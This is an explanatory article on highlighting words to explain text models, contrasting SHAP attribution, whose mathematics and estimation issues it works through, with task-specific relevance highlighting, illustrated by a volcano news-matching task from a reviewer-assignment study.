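# Highlighted text as an explanation: SHAP attribution compared with task-specific relevance highlighting

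## What can a highlight on a text tell its reader?

Software often explains a computer model's output on a text by highlighting words. The model takes a document and produces a category, such as "hate speech", or a number, such as a score for how well a CV fits a job. The software then colours some of the words, often more strongly where a word counts for more, and shows the text to the person who has to act on the output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' outputs understandable, have developed many methods for choosing which words to colour. The colours mean different things under different methods, and readers usually can't tell from the page which meaning applies.

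*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how an editor at one machine-learning journal chooses reviewers for a new paper. The editor sees every reviewer without a conflict of interest, sorted by affinity score, and has to assign three of them. An affinity score is a number a model computes to measure how well two documents match, in this case the submitted paper and a reviewer's earlier work. A language model typically turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

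The top scores in such a ranking can be nearly equal. In an example from Kim and colleagues, three reviewers score 0.81, 0.79 and 0.78, so the editor has very little basis for choosing between them. They also cite a 2022 survey of people who oversee reviewing at language-processing conferences, in which 20% called affinity scores "not very useful or not useful at all". Recruiters who screen CVs with matching software similarly complain that the matches are too general, so they end up reading profiles further down the list by hand. A content moderator faces the same kind of problem when a model flags a post as hate speech and they must decide whether to take it down.

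### The model's score and the reader's decision

Suppose the software now highlights parts of each reviewer's publications. The editor might want to learn two different things from the highlights: which words affected the model's score, and which passages are relevant to the editor's decision.

A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Feature attribution gives each part of the input, here each token, a number for its contribution to the model's output. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a function from n tokens to n numbers. People often read these numbers causally, expecting that changing a token with a high number will alter the output more than changing one with a low number. In SHAP, the best-known method, a token's number is its average effect on the output over all orders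 in which the tokens could be revealed. An attribution highlight shows these numbers as colors on the text.

A task-specific highlight marks passages that bear on the question the reader must answer. Joon Sik Kim, first author of the matching paper, has built a tool for editors that uses this kind of highlight. It fetches a reviewer's past papers and computes an affinity score between the submission's abstract and each paper's abstract. It then compares the abstracts sentence by sentence and highlights nouns that the paired sentences share. These nouns show the editor where the two pieces of research overlap. They do not explain the affinity score, even though the same language model is used for both the score and the sentence comparison.

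Suppose a submission proposes a new optimisation method for deep learning. Many reviewers have worked on deep learning in some form, and the vocabulary they share with the submission could account for most of a high score. The editor needs to find out whether a reviewer has worked on this type of optimisation method.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, state the distinction formally. In their notation, f is the function that gives the true answer for every input X, and g is the model, which errs wherever f(X) ≠ g(X). A doctor, judge or loan officer mainly wants to understand f. An auditor who checks whether a model complies with the law wants to understand g and its errors. Most explanation methods derive explanations from g, and Chen and colleagues argue that such an explanation cannot by itself improve anyone's understanding of f. The reader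 also needs some knowledge of the task to judge whether the model's reasons make sense.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. A highlighted span from a trusted source can pass this test if it answers a factual question, because the reader can check the answer against the span. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's judgement of whether a review is favourable typically doesn't allow such a check. Their rule may be a little too strict, since Fok and Weld acknowledge that attribution can sometimes reveal a reason so far from what the reader expected that the reader discards the recommendation.

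### Where the answers coincide and where they part

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an attribution method slightly older than SHAP, with the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for that prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor would look at the same entries in the record. An attribution highlight and a task-specific highlight would therefore colour much the same words here, and the doctor could use either without knowing which it was.

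In the other text example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Seeing "Posting" highlighted doesn't help a reader understand what a message is about, but it is a very useful warning to someone deciding whether to use the classifier.

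That classifier is now old, but models still learn from accidents of their data. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict whether claims at the UK Employment Tribunal succeed. Researchers can rarely obtain the documents that parties file before a hearing, so these models learn from material drawn from the judgments, which judges write once they know the outcome. One fairly simple model gave heavy weight to the phrase "claimant failed to" when it predicted a loss. The prediction may well be right, and an accurate attribution highlight would colour the phrase. But the phrase is no use to a lawyer whose claim has not yet been heard, because it reports the tribunal's own finding. The model also used other signals, so the highlights on a given case could mix reasons a lawyer would accept with phrases that reveal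 the outcome.

The answers also differ when the model is plainly wrong. For example, a model might flag a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. An attribution highlight would correctly show that the slur drove the score, but the moderator's decision depends on the sentence that condemns the slur. That sentence is the deciding passage, the part of a document that settles the reader's choice, and it may not be highlighted at all.

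### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Researchers still use both terms in these senses, including Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*.

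A highlight on "Posting" can be faithful but not at all plausible. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and relies on a sensible-looking explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. Written explanations from language models raise the same worry. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model can give a coherent psychological account of a choice without identifying what produced the choice.

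A highlight can help readers make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of hypothetical software that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Readers would decide better with it because the coloured punctuation would look implausible and make them doubt the wrong answers, yet the colours would be a false account of the model every time.

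For this reason, researchers measure the two properties separately. In hate speech detection, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) measures plausibility as the overlap between the tokens in a model's explanation and the tokens that human annotators marked. Suppose annotators marked four tokens and the explanation marks five, including three of those four. Then precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1, which combines the two, is 2 × (3/5 × 3/4) / (3/5 + 3/4), or about 0.67. Faithfulness tests don't use the human annotations. One test removes the tokens the explanation marked and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Another keeps only those tokens and measures how much of the confidence remains.

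A task-specific highlight should be judged by whether it marks the deciding passage. Faithfulness in this sense does not apply to it, because it does not describe the model.

### Guessing at a highlighter's purpose

Schuff and colleagues point out that readers of marked text also consider who marked it and why. A person might mark passages that are easy to forget, passages that are surprising, or a summary to reread later. When software marks the text, readers can assume a purpose like these even though there may have been none.

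Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two ways a reader is likely to interpret a highlight. On the summary reading, the marked text was selected before the decision and contains everything that informed it. On the evidence reading, the marked text supports a decision already made, and there may be more support elsewhere. An editor who takes the marked text for a summary will feel free to skip the unmarked text, while one who takes it for a single piece of evidence should keep reading.

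In one example, two fictional models both classify a long, mixed customer review of a book holder as positive. One model highlights only the word "nice", while the other highlights enough of the review to summarize it. A user who wants to argue about whether the product's sturdiness affected the result can at least start from the longer highlight. The word "nice" would support a positive result no matter what had produced it.

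Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a highlight can safely be read as a summary, even in systems where one component selects words and a second decides from those words alone. The first component may in effect settle the answer itself and then select words that lead the second to it. In a film review they made up, the word "Iran" tips the model towards a negative rating, but the highlighted word is "disappointed".

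The colours in an attribution highlight show how far each token moved the model's score. A passage that barely moved the score stays pale, however much it matters to the reader, so it is a mistake to read the highlight as a summary of the text.

### Three articles about a volcano

For an experiment, Kim and colleagues designed matching tasks that ordinary volunteers could do, as a stand-in for the work of editors and recruiters. One task uses a short summary of news about the eruption of Calbuco, a volcano in southern Chile, which began on 22 April 2015 and was its first since 1972 (NASA, *Calbuco Volcano Erupts*, 2015). The reader sees the summary beside three similar articles, each with its affinity score, and has to pick the article that the summary came from.

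The summary has three sentences. Calbuco erupted twice within 24 hours. The authorities issued a red alert for Puerto Montt, Puerto Varas and similar destinations. Volcanic flows raised river levels, and thousands of residents had to leave as a precaution.

Kim and colleagues drew the articles from a large collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. For the wrong answers, they chose the two other articles with the highest affinity scores for the summary. The original summary fitted all three articles, so they added the fact about the rivers, which only the right article contained.

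In the right article, the fact is in one sentence, about a further 2,000 residents of Chamiza who had to leave after mudflows raised the river. This was serious news, because such flows can level anything in their path, according to CTV News' *Chilean towns evacuated after mudflows detected in wake of volcanic blasts*. But the sentence sits among others about ash drifting into Argentina, an exclusion zone around the crater and a witness's memory of an enormous mushroom cloud, so a hurried reader could easily miss it.

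The river sentence is the deciding passage because the two eruptions and the red alert appear in all three articles. Colouring those shared details helps a reader confirm the event but not choose between the articles. A task-specific highlight has to mark the river sentence to help with that choice, but an attribution highlight will mark it only if its words moved the affinity score.

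## How does SHAP turn a model's score into coloured words?

One way to test whether the river sentence moved the affinity score is to hide it and measure how the score changes. Many attribution methods do something like this for every word, but the change depends on which other words are visible. Hiding "good" in "good film" should lower a sentiment model's positivity score, while hiding it in "not good" may raise the score. A method that gives each word one number has to average over such contexts, and SHAP is one rule for doing this.

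### The Shapley formula

The rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together, based on what each one adds across every possible order of joining. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this into a general method for explaining models, in which the parts of the input are the players and the model's output is the payoff. For a text, the players are usually tokens.

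Say the text has n tokens, and write v(S) for the model's score when only the tokens in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is the change in score when token i appears and the tokens in S are already visible. The first bracket is a weight. There are n! orders in which one could reveal n tokens, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them exactly the tokens in S come before i, so the weight is the share of orders in which token i meets that context. With three tokens, the context where nothing else is visible has weight 1/3, each of the two contexts with one other token has weight 1/6, and the context with both others has weight 1/3. The weights always add up to 1.

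Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, give the equivalent version for text, which is easier to picture:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(tokens before i, plus i) − v(tokens before i) ]

The SHAP software starts with every token hidden. It reveals them one at a time in some order, runs the model after each step, and credits the change in score to the token just revealed. Then it repeats this with other orders and averages each token's credits.

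### "Not good"

Suppose a sentiment model scores text from 0 (hostile) to 1 (favourable). With both words of "not good" hidden the score is 0.5. With "good" alone it is 0.9, with "not" alone 0.4, and with both words 0.1. Two words allow only two orders:

| Order of revealing | Change credited to "not" | Change credited to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
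| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −0.45 | +0.05 |

The two values sum to −0.40, which is the change from 0.5 to 0.1. On screen "not" would be deep blue and "good" barely pink.

Adding "good" first raised the score by 0.4, but adding it after "not" lowered the score by 0.3. Because these effects nearly cancel, a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that "good" had little effect on the score. If the two words' separate effects had added up, the phrase would have scored 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. It scored 0.1, so −0.7 is due to the combination. The Shapley formula gives half of that to each word, so "not" gets −0.1 − 0.35 = −0.45 and "good" gets 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05.

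A second model might score 0.5 with both words hidden, 0.55 for "good" alone, 0.05 for "not" alone and 0.1 for the phrase. It lowers the score by 0.45 for "not" and raises it by 0.05 for "good", whether or not the other word is present, so it doesn't account for negation. Its SHAP values are also −0.45 and 0.05, so the coloured text would be identical. A display with one colour per word can't distinguish the two models, though methods that also give values to pairs of tokens can.

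### From values to colours

SHAP's *text plot*, a page in the software library's documentation, shows text coloured to explain the output of a small, older sentiment classifier. Red text raises the model's output and blue text lowers it. One example is a fond review of a Mel Brooks film. The output is −2.17 with the review hidden and 3.63 with all of it visible. These are log-odds, where 0 means an even chance, so the model's probability that the review is positive rises from about 10% to 97%.

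"But" has the largest value in the review (2.49), ahead of "lovable" (2.39) and "impressive" (2.22). In "is truly impressive", the word "is" gets 1.68 and "truly" gets roughly zero. The opening, which calls the film easily the most underrated in Brooks's work, is faintly blue. A person asked to mark the praise in this review would mark it differently. The difference may not be a fault in the explanation, since "But" follows a list of complaints and could well have reversed the model's estimate. Still, a reader who wants to know what the reviewer liked has to ignore much of the red.

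The SHAP plotting function also scales the depth of colour to the largest value in the text, so the deepest red in one document can stand for a much smaller effect than the deepest red in another. When the function draws several texts together, it puts them on a common scale. The plotting code of shapiq, a related library, likewise sets the hue by the sign of the value and the opacity by its size.

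Some systems mark selected words instead of using shading. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a standard procedure for marking the unsafe words in a prompt. The procedure sums the values of the pieces that make up each word, then marks every word whose total is above a threshold. The threshold is the one that best reproduces a set of labelled words, by the F1 measure described earlier, so the number of marked words depends on the labels as well as the model. Highlights can also be drawn incorrectly in languages that run from right to left, a problem that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) measures and corrects for both SHAP and LIME.

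### What the sum rule guarantees

For any text, the exact SHAP values add up to the score of the full text minus the score with everything hidden, so the display accounts for the whole change in score. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. In the Brooks review, the score is −2.17 with everything hidden and 3.63 for the full text, and the values sum to the difference, 5.80.

Many other divisions would pass the same test, such as giving −0.20 to each word of "not good", which also adds up to −0.40. Lundberg and Lee add two more requirements. A feature that is absent from the input must get zero. If a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before in every context, that token's value must not fall. They show that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME, for example, can break the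 sum rule or the third requirement. This result is the main reason SHAP is well regarded.

All three requirements concern how the numbers relate to the model's output. They don't guarantee that a person will find the marked words useful.

Lundberg and Lee ran small studies with people. In one, a made-up sickness score was 5 if a patient had only fever or only cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the formula gives each symptom a value of 1. Thirty volunteers assigned credit in a way that agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods. This is evidence that people find the division reasonable when they already understand the model, but it gives little indication of whether the values help someone make a decision.

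*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested the second point with 159 participants, using tabular data rather than text. In the first experiment, students judged whether a model's positive predictions were correct. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP values and 61% after, a difference that was not significant. Weerts et al. point out that a strong theory does not by itself make an explanation useful.

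### What stands in for a hidden word

A model can't run on a text with gaps in it, so the software has to either replace the hidden tokens or delete them. The text masker in the SHAP library replaces them with the model's own mask token, or with three dots if the model doesn't have one. It can also replace a whole run of hidden tokens with a single mask. Enouen and colleagues use padding tokens, which normally fill out short inputs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) deletes the hidden tokens and runs the classifier on the remaining text.

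Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over all the values the hidden features might take, given the visible ones. For "___ good", that would mean trying "very", "not", "pretty" and so on, and weighting each result by how likely the word is. The library's text masker tries only one filler and does no averaging, so none of these fillers quite matches the definition. The proof that SHAP values are unique applies only after "hidden" has been defined, and each filler gives a different set of unique values.

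A film review with every token hidden should express no opinion, but the classifier gave the hidden Brooks review only a 10% chance of being positive, and gave another fully hidden review about 33%. If the hidden Brooks review had scored a neutral 0, the SHAP values for the Brooks review would have summed to 3.63 instead of 5.80. Some of the red in that display is therefore there because the model scores filler as negative. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* shifts the scores so that the empty text counts as zero, but this doesn't change any token's value, because a constant shift cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

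The same thing happens with "not good". Suppose a different filler changed the score with both words hidden to 0.3 and left the other three scores unchanged. The value of "not" would become −0.35, and the value of "good" would triple to 0.15.

Researchers don't agree on a safe filler for hidden tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the baseline determines what an attribution measures. Its model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it learned to treat a mask as missing information. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no such training, and zeros or padding are unfamiliar inputs to them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that every kind of masking has weaknesses but recommends a mask token as a clean baseline for language models, giving the example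 of hiding "green" in "He is a green hand". This recommendation seems too confident for models trained without masks. The example is also awkward, because a "green hand" is a beginner, and "hand" means something else without "green".

Some evidence suggests that comparisons between methods hold when the filler changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) proposes a family of attribution methods and tests them by removing the tokens they rank highest. When the test used padding tokens instead of zeros as filler, one of the new methods still came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But the test only compared methods, and the words that a method colours could still change with the filler.

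### Too many combinations

An exact calculation needs the model's score for every possible set of visible tokens. With n tokens there are 2ⁿ sets, which is 4 for "not good", about a million for a sentence of 20 tokens, and a 151-digit number for a page of 500. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) calls the exact calculation intractable for inputs of thousands of tokens, and *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to financial text, also lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation. Almost every SHAP highlight on a real document is therefore an estimate.

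The simplest estimate uses a random sample of perhaps a hundred orders. Lundberg and Lee's alternative, Kernel SHAP, samples sets of visible tokens and fits a linear model to the scores, with one coefficient per token. With the right weights on the sets, the coefficients approach the Shapley values. These weights are much larger for sets with very few or very many visible tokens, where the effect of a single token is easiest to see. With ten tokens, a set with one visible token gets 70 times the weight of a set with five. By default, the SHAP library takes at most 2n + 2,048 samples, which means up to 3,048 runs of the model for the 500-token page.

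The other way to reduce the number of runs is to treat several tokens as one player. The SHAP library's partition method arranges the tokens in a tree, works out the credit for large groups, then divides each group's credit among its parts. Game theorists call the results Owen values. The number of runs then grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each token. Owen values can differ from ordinary Shapley values because a token shares credit within its own branch of the tree first, but the two agree for a linear model.

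Even this is often too slow, so the software may stop before it has split every group. The text plot then shows each unsplit stretch in a single colour. In one of the film reviews, a passage of 82 tokens is a single red block with a value of 1.31. It contains both "insightful students" and "pathetic teachers' pomp", but the display doesn't show which words raised the score or whether any lowered it. If "not good" were a single group, it would get −0.40 and one shade of blue. The reader would at least see that the phrase as a whole counted against the review, which is harder to see when the words are coloured separately.

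*llmSHAP* (2025) examines which Shapley guarantees still hold when the scores come from a language model. The full calculation still gives equal values to tokens that contribute equally in every context, and zero to a token that never changes the score. A shortcut that slides a window along the text needs less computation but changes the underlying game, so its values measure something different from SHAP values rather than just approximating them less precisely.

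### Other ways to score words

LIME also hides random words and fits a linear model to the scores. It gives most weight to versions close to the original text, using a rule of thumb rather than the Shapley weighting. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to whole sentences, deleting some from the prompt and joining the rest.

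Integrated gradients needs access to the model's internals. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients moves the embedding in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output responds at each step. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, layer by layer, until each input token has a share of it.

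An attention map colours tokens by the weights a model uses to combine information from different positions in the text. An ordinary run of the model produces these weights, so the map takes little extra computation. But a large weight doesn't establish that the output would change without the token, and Enouen and colleagues say the fidelity of attention scores is still debated.

### Long documents and generated answers

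SHAP was easiest to apply to short texts and to models that return one number, but language models process documents of many thousands of tokens and reply in sentences. TextGenSHAP, the method of Enouen and colleagues, addressed both problems for the models of 2023. To handle long documents, it computes values for whole passages first, then for the sentences and words within only those passages whose value passes a threshold. To handle replies in sentences, it treats each input token as a voter for one of the answers the model might give and measures how much the token raises each answer's probability.

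TextGenSHAP also saves time on the many nearly identical runs. Hiding a few tokens often leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the software checks whether an earlier answer still holds before generating a new one. With ten documents and 100 random orders, the standard calculation took 12 to 20 hours for one question, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour. Using ten orders instead of 100 cut the larger model's time to five minutes.

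Enouen and colleagues then used the values to reorder search results, which tests whether high-scoring passages are relevant to a question. On one dataset, their measure of how highly the relevant passages ranked rose from 84.2 to 88.5, while attention weights reached 88.4. On a second dataset, with sparser relevance labels, TextGenSHAP made the order worse (77.3 against 80.2), although it improved the order once the researchers had used a model to help fill in the missing labels. So passages that influence an answer are often relevant, but attention weights find relevant passages about as well and take much less computation.

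Other methods trace a generated answer back to its sources. *TokenShapley* (2025) assigns values to individual tokens of the source text. The paper compares its method with ContextCite, which fits a linear model with one weight per sentence because one weight per token would take too much computation.

### Letting the reader choose the groups

If words must be grouped, it makes sense to use meaningful groups. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user decide where groups begin and end. The user can start from words, sentences or paragraphs and then select phrases to separate. The tool hides groups, collects ten replies from the language model for each altered text, counts how many contain a given answer, and estimates the groups' values with Kernel SHAP.

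In their worked example, GPT-4o mini has to say whether a customer should try a restaurant. The restaurant serves only steak tartare and the customer won't eat raw meat, so the model correctly answers no. When each sentence was a group, the two sentences containing these facts got the highest values. But those sentences contain other information too, and the user wanted to know whether the model had picked up that tartare was the only dish. After the user made phrases such as "signature and only dish" into separate groups, those phrases also got high values. The explanation's fidelity score, which comes from a gradual version of the faithfulness tests described earlier, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

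The final picture looks much like a task-specific highlight because it marks the facts that settle the question. This is partly because a person who already knew the answer chose where each phrase began and ended. The model's behaviour determined the phrases' values, but an automatic method would have had to find the phrases too.

Ten people, six of them experienced in machine learning, used the tool to make explanations for tasks ranging from judging restaurant reviews to answering questions about long articles. Four experts compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, SHAP's partition method and MExGen. MExGen starts from large blocks and refines only the block with the highest value. The experts chose the human-made explanation as most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and the partition method's in 8%. The participants without machine-learning experience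 found the tool hard to use, rating its ease of use 3.0 out of 7, while the experienced participants rated it 5.0. But those without experience gave slightly higher ratings for how much it helped them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8).

With four judges, this result is only a hint about which explanation people prefer. The judges picked the explanation that best informed them about the model's logic and correctness, but nobody measured whether it helped them make better decisions. Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge that their fidelity score is somewhat circular, because both the explanation and its test work by removing text.

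### Training a network to do the highlighting

SHAP and LIME run the model many times for every new document. A trained explainer does most of that computation in advance, during training. FastSHAP, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* builds on, trains a second network to predict the Shapley values directly, so a new input needs only one pass through that network.

In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to produce a mask, which gives every token a number from 0 to 1. They object that SHAP and LIME tend to mark scattered tokens, or to give small values to so many tokens that together these outweigh one large value. Their network multiplies each token's embedding by its mask number, which reduces the token's influence without changing its meaning. During training, the network is rewarded when the classifier is still right with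 the mask applied, and when the classifier is uncertain with the mask inverted, so that only the supposedly unimportant tokens remain. It is penalised for masks that reveal too much or too little, and for masks whose values change sharply between neighbouring tokens. This last penalty produces continuous highlighted stretches, which are easier to read, but it could also colour tokens only because they are next to important ones.

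Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA sequences and left prose to future work. Their classifier named the right genus for 71.7% of sequences (averaged over genera) without masks, 69.9% with the masks applied, and 5.7% with the masks inverted. The masks clearly separate what the classifier needs from what it doesn't, although they mark a lot as relevant, with two thirds of the values above 0.5. Training took under 16 hours, and producing masks for all 103,638 test sequences took 20 minutes. LIME took 26 seconds per sequence at each of three levels of classification, so the full test set would have taken about three months.

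Rounding every mask value to 0 or 1, like marking text with a single-colour highlighter, reduced accuracy on the genus from 69.9% to 40.9%. A good part of the information the classifier used was in tokens that a shaded display would show as pale.

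## How does task-specific highlighting choose its passages?

A developer who wants to highlight text relevant to the reader's question must first define that question. This is easy in the volcano task, where the right article is the one that supports all three sentences of the summary. Kim and colleagues designed two highlighters for this task, Co-occurrence and Semantic, which follow the same steps and differ only in how they measure the similarity of two sentences.

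### From summary sentences to coloured passages

The software splits the summary and the article into sentences and scores how similar each summary sentence is to each article sentence. A three-sentence summary and a 30-sentence article produce 90 scores. For each summary sentence, the highlighter keeps the three article sentences with the highest scores. With a three-sentence summary, it marks at most nine article sentences, and fewer if the same one is chosen for more than one summary sentence. Kim and colleagues treat three as a setting that developers can change for longer texts.

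Each summary sentence has its own colour. In the Calbuco example, pink marks the passages most similar to the sentence about two eruptions, blue those most similar to the one about the red alert, and yellow those most similar to the one about the rising rivers. More similar passages get a darker shade. Within a marked sentence, phrases that match the summary word for word get the darkest shade, which hints at why the sentence is there.

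A reader who wants to check the rivers can scan all three articles for yellow. In the right article, both methods clearly mark the sentence about the residents of Chamiza. The SHAP display in the same experiment did not link claims to places in the article this way. It treated the whole summary as one input and used cyan for tokens that raised the affinity score and pink for tokens that lowered it.

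Kim and colleagues considered running SHAP separately for each summary sentence. They decided against it because the matching model scores the article against the entire summary, and SHAP is meant to explain the score the model gave. That seems like the right way to use SHAP, but it means the task-specific methods had a more helpful layout as well as a different way of selecting text.

### Counting shared words

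The Co-occurrence method measures similarity with ROUGE-L, which dates from 2004 and was designed for comparing a machine's summary with a human one. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Other words may come in between. If the summary sentence has m words and the article sentence has n, then

precision P = LCS / n

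recall R = LCS / m

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

If the summary sentence is "river levels rose in Chamiza" and the article sentence is "river levels rose due to volcanic flows", their longest common subsequence (LCS) is "river levels rose", which is three words long. Precision is 3/7, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 6/12 = 0.5.

"Rivers swelled after the eruption" describes much the same event as "river levels rose in Chamiza", but it scores 0 because the two share no words. Some software reduces words to their stems before comparing them. *DPS* (2025), a paper on summarising software design patterns, uses this option when computing ROUGE. With stemming, "rivers" would match "river" and F1 would rise to 0.2, but "swelled" and "rose" would still not match.

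The real Calbuco sentences show another weakness, which is that the score depends on the order of the words. The summary mentions the volcanic flows, then the river levels, then the evacuation, while the article sentence mentions them in the opposite order. A common subsequence has to keep the order, so it can't include all three. The longest one is "residents evacuated as a", four words, two of which carry almost no meaning. The sentences have 17 and 21 words, so F1 is 8/38, or about 0.21. The highlighter still marked the article sentence, because that sentence only had to score higher than nearly all the others in the article.

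### Comparing meanings

The Semantic method replaces word counting with sentence embeddings. It compares the embeddings u and v of two sentences by cosine similarity, the same measure that gives the affinity score for whole documents:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their direction counts. Suppose a model gave "river levels rose" the embedding (3, 4) and "rivers swelled" the embedding (4, 3). The phrases share no word, but their similarity would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If "ash drifted east" had the embedding (4, −3), its similarity to "river levels rose" would be 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

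This only works if the model gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, and an ordinary language model may not. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) started from BERT, a language model from 2018, and averaged its output over each sentence's tokens. They then trained the model on about a million pairs of sentences that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The network processed the two sentences separately, and a small classifier then predicted the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them. Training adjusted the network until the embeddings contained the information the classifier needed.

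Reimers and Gurevych tested Sentence-BERT against human ratings of how similar two sentences are. Averaged over seven datasets, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the ratings was 0.55 for BERT's averaged output without the extra training and 0.75 for the base version of Sentence-BERT. An older method that averages a fixed embedding for each word reached 0.61. A highlighter that uses embeddings from a language model without this training could therefore perform worse than one that averages word embeddings.

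Sentence-BERT is also fast, because it processes each sentence only once. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, BERT had to process nearly 50 million pairs, which took about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT took about five seconds. The difference hardly matters for three news articles, but it would matter to an editor searching the past papers of hundreds of reviewers.

The drawback of this faster method is that the model must compress each sentence before it can take the other into account. Reimers and Gurevych saw the effect on a set of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments in the set count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons, and matching tasks often depend on distinctions this fine. When the test topic was missing from the training data, Sentence-BERT's correlation with the human ratings was about 7 points (on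 a scale of 100) below that of BERT, which could compare the two arguments word by word.

High similarity also doesn't mean that two sentences agree. One of the wrong Calbuco articles reports a third eruption, and its opening sentence is probably close in meaning to the summary's sentence about two eruptions. Highlighting that sentence could still be useful, because a contradiction can rule an article out, but the reader has to judge whether the sentence supports the claim.

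Similar sentences can also be too general to help. Kim et al. asked a few colleagues to try R2P2, their tool for journal editors, on five pairings of a paper with a reviewer. The feedback was mostly positive, but some of the sentence pairs were the introductory sentences of the two abstracts. These showed that the reviewer worked in the right field, which the affinity score had already more or less established. One tester suggested using the usual structure of an abstract, in which the first sentence names the field and the last few give details specific to the paper.

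### Summaries that ignore the question

Kim and colleagues included a generic summary highlight in their experiment as an alternative that also picks out whole sentences and saves the reader time. They used BERTSum, a summariser that Liu and Lapata built on BERT in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (2019). BERTSum produces an embedding for every sentence in the document, passes these through further layers that relate the sentences to one another, and computes the probability that each sentence belongs in the summary. It learns to do this from documents in which the sentences that belong in the summary are already labelled. In the experiment, the software highlighted three sentences per article in a single colour.

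BERTSum takes only the article as input, so it would mark the same three sentences whether the reader wanted to know about the rivers, the ash or the airports. Liu and Lapata state the underlying assumption that summary sentences contain the document's most important content. That may be true for someone who wants the gist, but the three articles in the Calbuco task have nearly the same gist. The river sentence is a minor detail in its article, and BERTSum gave it no visible highlight.

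Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, noticed the same limitation when they used BERTSum to help people screen research papers. BERTSum was particularly bad at marking text about the participants, which people needed to decide whether a paper described a study of adults aged 60 or over. It did better on whether the study involved technology for online social interaction, which depends more on a paper's objective. An abstract's main message usually includes the objective, so a summary can contain the answer by chance.

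### Extracting an answer, or returning nothing

Ramírez and colleagues also tried a method that takes the question into account, using a version of BERT trained to answer questions by extracting a span, a continuous stretch of text that contains the answer. Such a model reads the question and the document together. It scores each token separately as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then returns the span whose start and end scores have the highest sum. Ramírez and colleagues showed people this span as a highlight and left the decision to them.

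The span highlights were shorter than the summariser's and better overall, but a large share of the highlights from every automatic method were unhelpful. The span highlights also changed with the wording of the question, so a developer would have to test several phrasings. For example, "Does the study involve older adults?" and "How old were the participants?" may lead to different spans.

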